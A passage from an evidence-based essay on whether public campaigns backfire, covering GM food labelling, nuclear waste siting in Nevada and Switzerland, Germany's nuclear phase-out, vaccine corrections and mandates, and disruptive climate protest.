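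Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on GM food, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Congress overrode it within the month with a weaker national scheme, but many manufacturers had already changed their packets. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) used the law as a natural experiment in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*. They combined surveys from 2014 to 2017, in which more than 7,800 people rated their attitude to GM food on a five-point scale, and compared the change in Vermont with the change in the rest of the country (difference-in-differences). Opposition fell in Vermont after the labels appeared and continued to rise elsewhere. Kolodinsky and Lusk estimated that labelling had reduced opposition by 19%.

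The estimate assumes that, without labels, opinion in Vermont would have moved in parallel with opinion elsewhere. Only one state was in the treated group, so some other local event could have caused the difference. Vermonters had also asked for labels and may have been pleased to get them. But several large manufacturers labelled packets nationwide, which would tend to make the measured difference too small. The result is hard to reconcile with the industry's prediction that a plain statement on the packet would frighten people, though it doesn't prove that labels always calm them.

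Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give shoppers a sense of control, which British retailers said the mixed soya had taken away. If that explanation is right, the companies that defeated Proposition 37 somewhat hindered their deeper aim, public acceptance of GM food, and would have been better off losing. Nobody can check this for California, because it never had the labels.

Governments are now making the same choice about gene-edited food, which comes from organisms whose own DNA scientists have changed, often without adding genes from another species. Since November 2025 England has had a separate approval system for gene-edited plants whose changes could have arisen through traditional breeding, and it requires no label on the food. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Union's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to exempt a similar class of plants from most GM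 rules, with labels on seeds but not on food. The Vermont result suggests that labeling the food would have been less risky for its makers than they tend to assume. Without labels, opponents can repeat the 1996 complaint that shoppers had no choice.

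## What do the campaigns for nuclear power and waste sites show?

Nuclear power stations leave spent fuel that stays dangerous for more than 100,000 years, and most governments that have a plan for it intend to bury it. In 1986 the US Department of Energy was considering three burial sites, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. The next year Congress kept only the Nevada site, Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles north-west of Las Vegas. Nevada had no nuclear power stations, and in 1989 its legislature banned storing the waste in the state. The nuclear industry then advertised to change Nevadans' minds. Like Monsanto's British campaign, this one had no control group, but pollsters questioned Nevadans before, during and after it.

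### The Nevada Initiative

The American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry lobby, began funding the campaign in January 1991. *Friends, foes claiming support in polls on Yucca Mountain project* (Reno Gazette-Journal, 1991) reports that it planned to spend $8.7 million on advertising over three years, or about $7 per Nevadan. *Nevada Bets Against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), an article for a newsletter hostile to corporate public relations, describes the plan. Its designers were Nevada political insiders, including a key adviser to the governor. They used military language, saying television advertisements would provide "air cover". The campaign would hire local reporters to present the industry's side to their colleagues, and the governor's adviser would train Energy Department scientists as a "scientific truth response team" to answer critics. The planners expected opponents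 to come into the open, fight and eventually negotiate, but admitted that Nevadans had taken "a lifetime to build up fears and resentments" about nuclear energy.

The advertisements began in October 1991, narrated by Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster. One showed a train ramming a lorry that carried a waste cask, to demonstrate that the cask would survive. In others, government scientists explained that the waste could not explode.

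Within weeks a utility executive leaked the plan to anti-nuclear groups, along with a confidential letter asking power companies for a special payment to fund it. The lobby's vice-president had said on television that the campaign existed only "to inform and educate the public". Newspapers contrasted his words with documents about pressing the state to cooperate. The governor wrote to other governors to ask whether electricity customers should be paying for the campaign. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied each advertisement with a character called Ron Ditto, who had given up his audience's respect in exchange for money, and a restaurant boasted of a tomato that had survived a collision with a train.

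Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada initiative*, give three causes for the campaign's failure. Its managers misunderstood what the dispute was about, they tried to manipulate opinion covertly and were found out, and, most importantly, they lacked the public trust they needed to talk credibly about risk. All three researchers worked at Decision Research, a firm that ran surveys for the state office overseeing the project, so they were not neutral, but the polls support their claim about trust.

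### What viewers said the advertisements did to them

Decision Research polled more than 500 Nevadans between 25 October and 7 November 1991, about three weeks into the advertising. About 72% had seen the advertisements. Of these, fewer than 15% said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository, and 32% said less supportive. Almost half did not believe the advertisements. Stauber and Rampton call the pollsters industry-funded, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the figures they give match the poll that the repository's opponents released at news conferences around the same time.

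The following summer, *Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992) reported a telephone survey of 701 people in the Las Vegas area, 65% of whom had seen or heard the advertisements. Of the 454 people then asked whether the advertisements were truthful, 35% had no confidence that they were, and only six people had complete confidence. Asked how the advertisements had affected their trust in the government to build a repository, 3.3% said they had increased it, almost 41% said they had reduced it and 60% said they had not changed it. Those shares add up to about 104%, so at least one is wrong. If only one is, the share who lost trust is about 41% or about 37%.

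An earthquake also struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain on 29 June, during the interviews. Mushkatel and Pijawka interviewed 273 people before it and 428 after, and the second group rated the repository as somewhat riskier. Mushkatel and Pijawka did not report the two groups' answers about advertising separately, so some of the lost trust may be a reaction to the earthquake.

A later poll for the state had a similar result. WISE News Communique (1994), an anti-nuclear newsletter, reported that 10% of Nevadans said the advertisements had made them more supportive, while almost 30% said the advertisements had made them less supportive.

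### Whether opposition rose

Total opposition to the repository did not grow, although it should have if three times as many people became less favourable to it as became more favourable. *The 1991 Nevada State Telephone Survey* (Flynn, Mertz and Slovic, 1991) gives three measurements of opposition from before the campaign, which can be compared with the two later statewide polls.

| Statewide poll | Against the repository | In favour |
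|---|---|---|
| 1989, for the state | 69.4% | 14.4% |
| October 1990, for the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| March 1991, for the state | 80.2% | 15.4% |
| October–November 1991, advertisements on air | 74% | 19% |
| Reported in spring 1994, for the state | 69% | not given |

The wording varied a little, and the 1989 figure deserves some caution. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Technical Evaluation of Available State of Nevada Survey Instruments* (1993), a review for the Energy Department, outside survey experts judged the 1989 state questionnaire the weakest of nine, though they found no fatal flaws in any of them. In the Las Vegas area alone, 76.5% said in March 1991 that they would vote against the repository, and 74% told Mushkatel and Pijawka in 1992 that they opposed it.

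In the 1991 poll, about 23% of the whole sample (32% of the 72% who had seen the advertisements) said the advertisements had made them less supportive. But in March only 20% of Nevadans did not already oppose the repository, so at least some of that 23%, and probably most, were opponents before they saw an advertisement. They may have become angrier, or they may have been saying only that they disliked the advertisements. Asking people whether a campaign changed their minds is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after it.

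The remaining harm is a loss of trust in the Energy Department, which was poorly measured. The share of Nevadans who doubted that the department would disclose serious problems at Yucca Mountain was 75% in 1989, 64% in March 1991 and 71% by the 1994 report, so the rise after 1991 doesn't clearly show damage. Stauber and Rampton write that the industry's tactics came up repeatedly at hearings of a federal task force on public trust, and that people blamed the department for them. The department had lent the campaign its scientists, so this harm was foreseeable.

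The campaign also prompted volunteers to form a group to fight it, Citizens Against Nuclear Waste in Nevada, which claimed more than 1,100 members in its newsletter (CANWIN 1993). The group also claimed that public opposition had increased, but the polls above do not support this. By then the industry had turned to lobbying the legislature to bargain for federal money. It may have gained a little ground on this question too. In March 1991, 73% of Nevadans wanted the state to keep resisting even if that meant forgoing benefits, and in the 1994 report 64% wanted it to turn down any deal, although the two questions differed.

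But opposition rose in another series of polls, by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), from 59% in 1992 to 64% in 1994, 73% in 1996 and 75% in 1998. The rise continued for years after the advertisements ended, while Congress was debating bills to send the waste to a temporary store in Nevada. Those bills are a likelier cause than delayed damage from the campaign.

On this evidence the Nevada Initiative failed and probably did some harm to the department's reputation, but nobody has shown that the repository ended up with less support than it would have had without the campaign. So many Nevadans opposed the repository from the start that it had little support to lose. Opposition might have fallen faster without the advertisements, and no poll can rule that out. Nevadan opinion did not settle the matter, because Congress approved the site in 2002 over the state's formal veto. The project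 has had no funding since 2011, according to the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects, which still opposes it.

### What the industry could have known

Before the campaign began, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) had described its main obstacle in *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. They surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide. Nevadans' willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk was, especially to future generations, and that depended partly on whether they trusted the Energy Department to run it safely. Rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition. Kunreuther and colleagues recommended strict federal standards and local control over the site before anyone discussed compensation.

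In the March 1991 survey, the governor, who opposed the repository, ranked first among the officials and institutions Nevadans trusted on the matter, and the Energy Department was in the bottom group. A campaign built on government scientists vouching for safety therefore relied on a messenger Nevadans doubted.

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman used surveys from 1989 to 1991 to explain why demonstrations of safety would not help. They and their colleagues had asked 3,334 people for the first thoughts that came to mind about an underground nuclear waste repository. More than 56% of the 10,000 answers fell into two thoroughly negative categories, and the word "safe" came up 37 times. They argued that trust is quick to lose and slow to regain. An employer who catches a bookkeeper stealing once will hardly be reassured by a hundred honest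 days afterwards. Likewise, one accident can show that a repository is dangerous, but a film of a cask surviving a crash cannot show that it will be safe for centuries. They called it "naive" to hope that showing people safe waste management would win them over. The article came out in December 1991, after the advertisements had started, but its data were older.

This evidence predicted only that the campaign would fail, not that it would do harm, and it did fail. The surveys gave the industry a reason not to spend $8.7 million. The poll taken in the first weeks gave another, but the people in charge disagreed about how public opinion was changing. Carl Gertz, the Energy Department's manager at Yucca Mountain, responded to that poll by citing a university poll that found confidence in the experts. He also told the Reno Gazette-Journal that public meetings had convinced him southern Nevadans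 supported further study of the site.

### Offering a village money

Offering money made no difference in Nevada, but in Switzerland it seemed to reduce support. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, describes a 1993 survey of 305 people in central Switzerland, where the authorities were considering the village of Wolfenschiessen as a store for low- and medium-level radioactive waste. When asked whether they would accept the store in their community, 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then asked again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, with sums that varied between respondents from about $2,175 to $6,525 a year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. People who refused were then offered more, and only one of them changed their mind. In a second survey, in north-eastern Switzerland, acceptance fell from 41% to about 27%.

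Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that payment "crowds out" civic duty. In their account, people who would accept the waste because it has to go somewhere stop feeling that duty once they are offered money. This would also explain why the Nevada results were different. Payment can only crowd out duty where people feel it, and barely 15% of Nevadans were willing to accept the repository in the first place, compared with half the Swiss respondents.

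The result has other possible explanations. Respondents may have taken a large offer as a sign of a large risk, an idea economists have since developed into formal models of incentives as signals. The two researchers tested for this and found that few respondents saw a link between the money and the danger, but people may misjudge what swayed them. Respondents may also have been bargaining, although only one changed their mind when offered more, which counts against that. The same people also answered both questions in one interview, so some may have taken the second as an invitation to reconsider.

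Actual votes fit the survey's finding less well. In 1994, the voters of Wolfenschiessen accepted the repository with a compensation package on offer. The canton of Nidwalden, which had the final say, rejected the project in 1995 by about 52% to 48%, and again in 2002. The people who stood to receive the most money were among the more willing. There was no comparison vote without compensation, so this does not refute the survey, but it suggests that in practice an offer cuts support by half at most.

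Later work suggests that the effect of offering benefits depends on the type of facility. In *Mitigation and Benefits Measures as Policy Tools for Siting Potentially Hazardous Facilities* (2001), Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther used a national American survey to compare prisons, landfills, incinerators and nuclear waste repositories. Benefits increased support more for the less frightening facilities, and people wanted assurances about safety first. The sponsor of a nuclear site should therefore expect money to be useless if it is offered before those assurances, and possibly harmful where many people are already willing to accept the site for other reasons.

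### Germany: a campaign that won

Campaigns against nuclear power have had a better record than campaigns for it, and the German one fully achieved its goal. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the movement helped found the Green Party, which negotiated a phase-out in 2000 as part of the national government. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. It reversed course after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, with an important state election less than two weeks away, and took the oldest reactors offline. The last three closed in April 2023. Other countries kept their reactors after the same accident, so the decades of campaigning very probably made a difference, though nobody can say how much.

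Whether this victory harmed the cause depends on what the cause was. Anyone who wanted an end to nuclear power got it, but many campaigners also wanted to protect people and the environment, and the best-known estimate suggests that the closures harmed both. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, studies the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. It uses hourly power station records to train a statistical model that predicts what each plant would have produced had the reactors stayed open, which is an estimate of the missing comparison, Y₀. Fossil fuel plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. The first version, from 2019, estimated that the closures added about 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 4% of Germany's total emissions, and that air pollution from the extra burning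 killed about 1,100 people a year. It put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The 2022 version lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) calculated that Germany could prevent about 16,000 deaths and 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2035 if it cut coal power rather than nuclear power from its remaining reactors.

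Defenders of the phase-out usually point out, correctly, that wind and solar power more than replaced the reactors and that Germany burned less fossil fuel in 2020 than in 2010. But the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. A better objection is that power stations across the European Union share a cap on carbon dioxide, so extra emissions in Germany should leave fewer permits for everyone else. However, a large surplus of permits weakened that effect in the 2010s, and the cap does not directly limit soot and sulphur, which account for most of the estimated deaths.

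Accident risk is harder to settle with numbers. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the closures to seem worthwhile. Someone who thinks deaths in a rare catastrophe are worse than the same number of scattered deaths will reject this calculation because of a difference in values.

The most serious doubt is whether Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if its reactors had stayed open, as Jarvis and colleagues assume. The coalition that negotiated the first phase-out also passed the law that guaranteed payments to renewable producers, and the prospect of losing the reactors helped sustain political support for those payments. If the phase-out brought forward even a modest part of Germany's wind and solar power, its true cost is smaller than the estimates, and possibly much smaller. No statistical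 model of power stations can measure this effect, because it depends on what German politicians would have done without the phase-out.

By June 2011, campaigners could have known the direct effect of closing Germany's nuclear plants. Merkel told parliament that month that the country would need more fossil fuel power stations as a result. Some campaigners accepted that coal and gas would fill part of the gap, because the closures would end the risk of an accident.

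## When have vaccination campaigns and mandates lowered vaccination?

Health authorities count how many people get vaccinated, so a vaccination campaign that backfires should be easier to detect than one for GM food or a nuclear repository. Yet much of the evidence of harm comes from surveys of what people intend to do. It also covers quite different activities: messages to the public, lobbying by a manufacturer, and mandates (laws or rules that require a vaccine for school, work or daily life).

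### Corrections and wary parents

Experiments have rarely found that factual corrections backfire, but two experiments on vaccines did. In the summer of 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested messages that American health agencies were giving parents about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. They asked 1,759 parents about their attitudes to vaccines and, about twelve days later, randomly assigned each parent to one of five groups. The first group read a statement from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that the vaccine does not cause autism. The second read about the symptoms of the three diseases, the third saw photographs of sick children, and the fourth read a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles. The control group read about feeding birds.

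The correction reduced the belief that vaccines cause autism. But among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes, it also lowered the estimated share who said they were very likely to give a future child the vaccine, from 70% in the control group to 45% among those who read the correction. This drop was large enough to lower intentions across the whole sample, although other parents' intentions did not change significantly. In the same third, the hospital story raised the estimated share who thought serious side effects very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%. None of the four messages significantly raised any group's intention to vaccinate.

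*Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) describes the second experiment, which took place in October 2012. Of 1,000 American adults, 43% thought the flu vaccine could give people the flu. Some read the CDC's correction of this myth, some read about the dangers of flu, and a control group read neither. Among the 24% who were very worried about side effects, the correction cut belief in the myth from 70% to 51%, but it also cut the share who said they were likely to get the vaccine from 46% to 27%. It had no significant effect on the intentions of everyone else.

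Nyhan and Reifler infer that worried people who lost one objection thought of others to defend their existing attitude, but they could not observe this directly. The groups were also small. Dividing the worried group by three gives about 80 people per message, and the corresponding figure in the MMR trial is a little under 120. In groups that small, an effect tends to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated it, so the true drops were probably smaller.

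Later researchers mostly did not find these drops. Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017), in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, gave the same MMR correction and the same passage about birds to 585 parents recruited online. Average intention to vaccinate was about 5.1 on a six-point scale with or without the correction. However, only 38 of these parents had clearly negative attitudes, and people who dropped out early were more negative than those who stayed. The study is therefore evidence against a general fall in intentions but provides very little evidence about hostile parents. Kathryn Haglin repeated the flu experiment in *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) and found no drop in intentions among worried people.

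A third alarming result came from *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017), an experiment with 120 participants in four groups. It reported that a leaflet setting vaccine myths beside the facts strengthened belief in the myths and weakened intentions to vaccinate a week later. The repeat, *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, had 380 British participants and found that the same leaflet reduced worry about side effects and belief in the link with autism. It did not change intentions to vaccinate, and there was no backfire among the most hesitant third. In the Netherlands, the trial *A media intervention applying debunking versus non-debunking content to combat vaccine misinformation* found that older people who watched a debunking video had 2.4 times the odds of rejecting the autism myth, compared with those who watched a video without debunking.

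A health agency reading the literature in 2015 had good reason to worry that its own website might put people off vaccination. Later trials removed most of that reason, but none recruited enough parents hostile to vaccines to settle the question for them. Both the original experiments and the repeats showed that a correction can change what people believe about a vaccine without making them more willing to have it. Nobody in these experiments checked who was actually vaccinated.

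### Merck and the HPV vaccine

In June 2006 American regulators approved Gardasil, a vaccine from the drug company Merck against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted infection that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Merck immediately began pressing states to require it for girls entering the sixth grade, at about age 11, by lobbying legislators and giving money to Women in Government, an organisation of female state legislators. *Understanding HPV Vaccination Policymaking in Rwanda* cites a study by Mello, Abiola and Colgrove (2012) of six American states where Merck supplied scientific information about the vaccine and suggested policy strategies. The study drew on interviews with 73 people involved in the debates, most of whom accepted lobbying by vaccine makers in principle but thought Merck had been too aggressive and too secretive.

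On 2 February 2007 Governor Rick Perry of Texas bypassed the legislature and ordered that sixth-grade girls be vaccinated against HPV. Reporters soon found that his former chief of staff was a lobbyist for Merck and that the company had given money to his election campaign. On 20 February Merck said it would stop lobbying for school requirements because its role had become a distraction from preventing cancer. The Texas legislature overturned Perry's order that spring.

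Some of the opposition to HPV vaccine mandates was foreseeable. *How Did We Get Here*, a review of vaccine hesitancy, notes that the public health historian James Colgrove listed the likely objections in 2006: a preference for natural healing, dislike of state power, mistrust of drug companies and a feeling that children get too many shots. Religious groups feared that the vaccine would undermine their teaching on abstinence. Bioethicists doubted that a state could justify requiring a vaccine against an infection that children don't catch from classmates. The review also cites a 2007 poll in which fewer than 18% of Americans said they could trust drug companies' advertisements most of the time, and about 70% agreed that the companies put profits ahead of people. Given that mistrust, Merck was a poor advocate for a mandate, as the Energy Department was for Nevada's repository.

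Merck's lobbying failed to get most states to require the HPV vaccine. Legislators in about half the states introduced bills in 2007, but only Virginia and Washington, DC, adopted requirements in the next few years, and both gave parents generous opt-outs. *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States* (2026) reports that California, which considered a bill in 2007, still had no requirement. It is harder to say whether more states would have acted if Merck had not lobbied. The legal scholar Dan Kahan thought so, arguing in 2013 that the hurried push for mandates had turned the HPV vaccine into a partisan issue. He contrasted it with the hepatitis B vaccine, which also protects against a sexually transmitted infection but entered school requirements in the 1990s through routine procedures and with little fuss. The comparison is suggestive, but doctors could give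 the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, so parents didn't have to think about their daughters' sex lives.

Gollust and colleagues (2010) found in a survey experiment that reading about the controversy lowered support for HPV vaccine requirements. But the share of American girls aged 13 to 17 with at least one dose rose from 25% in 2007 to 57% in 2013. That was still far below the share who had received the adolescent booster against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough, which reached 86% by 2013. Some of the gap arose because many states required the booster for school. The HPV vaccine also took three doses at the time.

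If Merck's lobbying kept more states from requiring the vaccine for school, the effect on vaccination may have been modest, because the requirements that did pass had mixed results. Washington, DC, and Virginia both had requirements, but *Preventing Cervical Cancer in the United States* reports that DC ranked second in the country for girls starting the vaccine and Virginia 28th. In focus groups, Virginia parents said that the government had no right to decide for them and that they had known too little about the vaccine when the mandate was introduced. Rhode Island required the vaccine for both sexes from 2015, and Thompson and colleagues (2018) estimated that this raised uptake among boys by about 11 percentage points and had no measurable effect among girls.

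The lobbying therefore probably harmed the campaign for mandates and the company's reputation. It may also have left fewer girls vaccinated, but this is unproven.

### Requiring one vaccine and losing another

A mandate can succeed for the vaccine it covers and still do harm if people respond by refusing others. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm (2016) tested this in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, in which 297 participants played a game with two vaccinations against invented diseases. The first vaccination was compulsory for some participants and voluntary for the rest, and the second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion made participants with negative attitudes to vaccination angrier, and their uptake of the second vaccine was 39% lower than that of similar participants who had a free choice both times.

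The experiment isolates the effect of compulsion, but players in a game do not have a doctor, a sick child or a school deadline. Vaccination fell among players with negative attitudes toward it, and Betsch and Böhm concluded that the damage would depend on how common such people are in a country.

During the pandemic, *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021), a set of surveys and experiments with 4,629 Germans and Americans, found that when mandates provoke reactance, people can become less willing to get a flu vaccine and to follow other COVID-19 precautions. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021), a survey and three experiments in the United States, found that requirements increased willingness to vaccinate, even among people with a strong general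 tendency to resist pressure. The two results are compatible because Albarracin and colleagues asked about the required vaccine, while Sprengholz and colleagues also asked about a different one.

Vaccination records show that mandates usually raise uptake of the vaccine they cover. *Coercion and Its Discontents*, a 2023 commentary on childhood mandates, concludes from a large literature that "mandates work", and that they work faster than media campaigns. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of 45 studies, reports that state mandates raised staff vaccination in American nursing homes by 5.4 percentage points where workers could not opt for regular testing instead, and by 2.2 points where they could. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* estimates that mandates raised uptake by about 3 to 6 points, nearly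 all of it within four weeks of the announcement, in a workforce that was already 84% to 88% vaccinated.

Mandates are rarely introduced without other measures, so their own effect is hard to isolate. When Poland made the pneumococcal vaccine compulsory for children born from 2017, it also made the vaccine free, and *Vaccination against Streptococcus pneumoniae in Children Born between 2015 and 2018* attributes the benefits partly to this and to the publicity.

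There is less evidence from outside the laboratory that requiring one vaccine lowers uptake of voluntary ones, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Moss and colleagues (2016) found that HPV vaccination was higher in American states that required other adolescent vaccines for school. A child who sees a doctor for a required vaccine may get the others at the same visit. The laboratory game had no equivalent of that visit.

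### COVID-19 mandates in American states

The most cited evidence of such a loss in real vaccination records is a 2024 paper by Stephen Rains and Adam Richards in the journal *PNAS*. According to *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, Rains and Richards compared vaccination in the two months before and after states imposed mandates on groups such as state employees. They saw no significant change in uptake of the COVID-19 vaccine. But compared with states that had banned vaccine requirements, states with mandates had lower uptake of COVID-19 boosters, and fewer of their adults and children got flu vaccines. Rains and Richards interpreted these differences as an effect of the mandates.

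The states that banned vaccine requirements were mostly Republican and already had lower vaccination, so Rains and Richards adjusted for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate to make them comparable to the states with mandates. Fitzgerald (2024) argued in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up* that this adjustment created the result.

For example, suppose 70% of residents are vaccinated against COVID-19 in each of two states. In the state that banned mandates, all 70% volunteered. In the state with a mandate, 60% volunteered and 10% got vaccinated only because their employer required it. Suppose also that half of all volunteers get a flu vaccine each year, but only a tenth of everyone else does. Flu vaccination is then 38% in the first state (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10) and 34% in the second (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10). The mandate appears to have lowered flu vaccination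 by four percentage points, although it discouraged nobody.

Fitzgerald reran the original code without the adjustment, and all three results changed sign. In the rerun, states with mandates had significantly higher uptake of boosters, adult flu vaccines and child flu vaccines.

| Association with being a mandate state (model coefficient) | With the adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 boosters | −0.072 | +0.045 |
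| Adult flu vaccine | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Child flu vaccine | −0.179 | +0.079 |

The adjustment would be harmless if mandates had no effect on COVID-19 vaccination. Rains and Richards found no such effect, but they acknowledged having too little data to detect small ones, and in the example a 10-point effect produces the whole illusion. After a published reply, Fitzgerald still attributed the result to the single control variable in *Response to "Reply to Fitzgerald"* (2024). Fitzgerald does not claim that mandates raised flu vaccination, since the states differ in many other ways. A fair reading is that Rains and Richards's paper cannot show whether mandates put people off other vaccines.

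Brosi, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, studied the 21 contiguous states that in 2021 banned various bodies from demanding proof of vaccination. They compared counties within 150 miles of those states' borders, before and after each ban. Overall, the bans had no significant effect. But in the ten states where a governor imposed the ban by executive order, weekly first doses rose by an extra 38% to 44% over the next eight weeks, mostly in counties with more Trump voters and more hesitancy. Brosi and colleagues suggest that people who had resented the threat of compulsion felt free to choose the vaccine once the governor removed that threat.

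If that is right, talk of mandates had been lowering vaccination substantially in those places. But the gain appears in only one of two subgroups, and there was no gain in eleven states whose legislatures passed the same ban. Several governors also issued their orders in April 2021, when states were opening vaccination to all adults on different dates, so an earlier opening on one side of a border could be mistaken for the effect of an order.

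### France's compulsory vaccines and health pass

There was reason to expect a backlash in France. In a 2016 survey of 67 countries, 41% of French respondents disagreed that vaccines were safe, the highest share in the survey. That year a committee led by the immunologist Alain Fischer recommended making more childhood vaccines compulsory until trust recovered. In 2017 the government announced that children born from 1 January 2018 would need eleven vaccines instead of three to attend nursery or school. Opponents included the national college of general practice teachers, which warned that compulsion could deepen the distrust it was meant to overcome. Some French sociologists of vaccination raised the same risk, and Betsch and Böhm's experiment from the year before also suggested that compulsion could backfire.

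Vaccination coverage was higher among babies born in the first months of 2018 than among those born a year earlier (Lévy-Bruhl and colleagues, 2019). The share with a first dose against meningitis C by seven months rose from about 39% to 76%, and the share with the combined vaccine that includes hepatitis B rose from about 93% to nearly 99%. There was no control group, but coverage of an established vaccine rarely doubles in a year by itself.

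Voluntary vaccines also did not suffer in the way the game predicted. HPV vaccination stayed optional, and the share of 15-year-old girls with at least one dose rose from under 30% in 2018 to about 41% in 2020. This is a loose test, because most of the girls' parents were not the parents of the new babies. In national surveys, about three quarters of adults were favourable to vaccination in 2016 and just over 80% in 2021. Confidence might have risen faster without compulsion, but the surveys show no sign of the loss that critics had predicted, so their warning looks like a false alarm.

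The health pass was a harsher measure. In April 2021 President Macron promised that the pass, which showed vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test, would never be required to enter everyday places. On 12 July he announced that people would need it for cafés, restaurants and long-distance trains. De Figueiredo, Larson and Reicher (2021) had already concluded from a British survey that vaccine passports might make some groups, especially younger people, less inclined to accept the vaccine.

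Over 900,000 people booked appointments within a day of the speech. Marches against the pass took place every Saturday and peaked on 7 August at about 237,000 people by the interior ministry's count. Despite the protests, the pass did not lower vaccination. Mills and Rüttenauer (2022) estimated what would have happened without it by building a "synthetic" France, a weighted average of countries that had no pass and whose earlier vaccination had followed a similar course. They estimated that the pass added about 3.8 million doses, with the increase starting about 20 days before it took effect. Oliu-Barton and colleagues (2022), using a different model, estimated that it had raised French coverage by 13 percentage points by the end of 2021.

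The warnings were partly right about attitudes. Ward and colleagues (2022) found that the pass had raised uptake without removing hesitancy, and that many French people had taken the vaccine while still doubting it. Such people might refuse the next vaccine if they aren't compelled to take it. For childhood vaccines, France has responded with more mandates, including, since January 2025, vaccines against further strains of meningitis.

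### The American retreat from school requirements

Some US states are moving away from vaccine mandates. In 2025 Idaho passed a law against requiring people to accept vaccines and other medical interventions, and that September Florida's surgeon general announced plans to end every vaccine requirement in the state. The share of American kindergartners with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from about 2.5% in the 2019–20 school year to 3.6% in 2024–25, and their MMR coverage fell from 95.2% to 92.5%. If COVID-19 mandates caused much of this, the harm could outweigh the few percentage points they added to vaccination among health workers.

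Opinion polls give the idea some support. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who wanted schools to require the MMR vaccine for healthy children fell from 82% in 2019 to 70% in March 2023. Among Republicans it fell from 79% to 57%. Yet in both years 88% of Americans thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. A fight over mandates would produce this pattern, in which people turn against compulsion but not against the vaccine.

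Research on legislation is also consistent with a backlash, but it does not isolate the effect of mandates. CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* reports a sharp rise in anti-vaccine bills in state legislatures, nearly one in ten of which became law. The party divide persisted after the researchers controlled for which party held the legislature or the governor's office. They attribute part of the rise to Republican lawmakers courting constituents who believe in medical freedom and parental rights. Those constituents had also lived through school closures, mask rules and disputes about the vaccine itself, any of which could have had the same effect. Organised opposition to school vaccines also long predates the pandemic.

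Experience abroad suggests that childhood vaccination can fall without mandates, and that mandates don't always lower it. Coverage also slipped in England, which has no school vaccine requirements and imposed a COVID-19 mandate only briefly, on care home staff. France had a far stricter COVID-19 pass than any American state, yet it has since added to the vaccines it requires for children. Governments may retreat from such requirements only where a political party takes up the resentment of COVID-19 mandates.

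The states retreating furthest from school vaccine requirements are also not the ones that imposed COVID-19 vaccine mandates. Florida banned such mandates in 2021. Its politicians campaigned against federal rules, including one for large employers that the Supreme Court blocked in January 2022, and against Democratic states' policies. If those federal and out-of-state mandates did weaken Florida's school requirements, a comparison of mandate states with ban states, like the one Rains and Richards made, would count Florida in the control group even though mandates had affected it.

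## Did disruptive climate protest harm the climate cause?

Climate groups cannot enforce their demands, and in the 2020s some of them blocked roads and interrupted public events to make governments listen. Just Stop Oil, founded in Britain in 2022, demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members blocked oil depots and motorways, threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and disrupted Wimbledon. For most of the group's existence, critics called it counterproductive. In March 2025 it announced an end to disruptive protest and claimed victory, because the Labour government elected the year before had adopted a ban on new oil and gas licences.

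### Attention without the message

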